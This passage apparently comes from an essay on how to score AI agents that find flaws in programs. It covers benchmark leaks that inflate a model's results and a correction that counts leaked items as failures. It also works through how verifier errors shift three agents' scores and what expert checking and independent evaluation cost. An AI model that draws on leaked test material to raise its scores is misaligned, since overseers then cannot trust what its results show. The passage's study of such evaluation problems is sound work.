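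*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* raises the objection that constant renewal makes it hard to track progress over time. Comparisons with the reference agent also address part of this objection, because old and new agents can each be compared with the same frozen agent even if they never attacked the same programs.

If someone discovers a leak after the test, the evaluator can count the leaked programs as failures for the affected agent. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applies this correction to four language models on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average before the correction, but fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and finished last. The correction is harsh because the model might have solved some of the leaked problems without the leak.

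### Verifier errors and expense

Automatic verifiers can raise false alarms or miss real faults. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), automated checkers raised 31 alarms on code written by AI agents, and a person who read the flagged code found all 31 to be false. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found 589 faulty programs that official tests had accepted, and demonstrated each fault by running the program on an input.

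Suppose the verifier in the three-agent test rejects 5% of valid findings and accepts 10% of invalid ones. On average, valid minus invalid changes from 30 to 27 for A, from 56 to 51.2 for B and from 16 to 18.6 for C. The order stays the same, but C gains because it has the most invalid findings. A severe penalty magnifies the effect of verifier errors. At L = 9, wrongly rejecting 5% of A's findings halves its score from 30 to 15. Developers should therefore be able to appeal, and the evaluator should have people recheck a random sample of accepted findings, because no developer will appeal a mistake in its favour.

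At half an hour per report, checking the three agents' 202 reports takes the evaluator about 100 hours of expert work for one round. Preparing good test material can cost far more. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 contracts, labelled by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys, at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or roughly $3,900 per contract. Planted flaws may be cheaper, but the evaluator has to pay for new ones each round because the design replaces 25 programs every time.

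Developers can afford to do this, but they also have a stake in the result. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses a similar problem with tools that help people work out what is true. It suggests that organisations with better incentives but smaller budgets concentrate on public evaluation, which could be cheaper than building the tools. For red-teaming agents, developers could pay a fixed entry fee to an independent evaluator that owns the targets and publishes every result.
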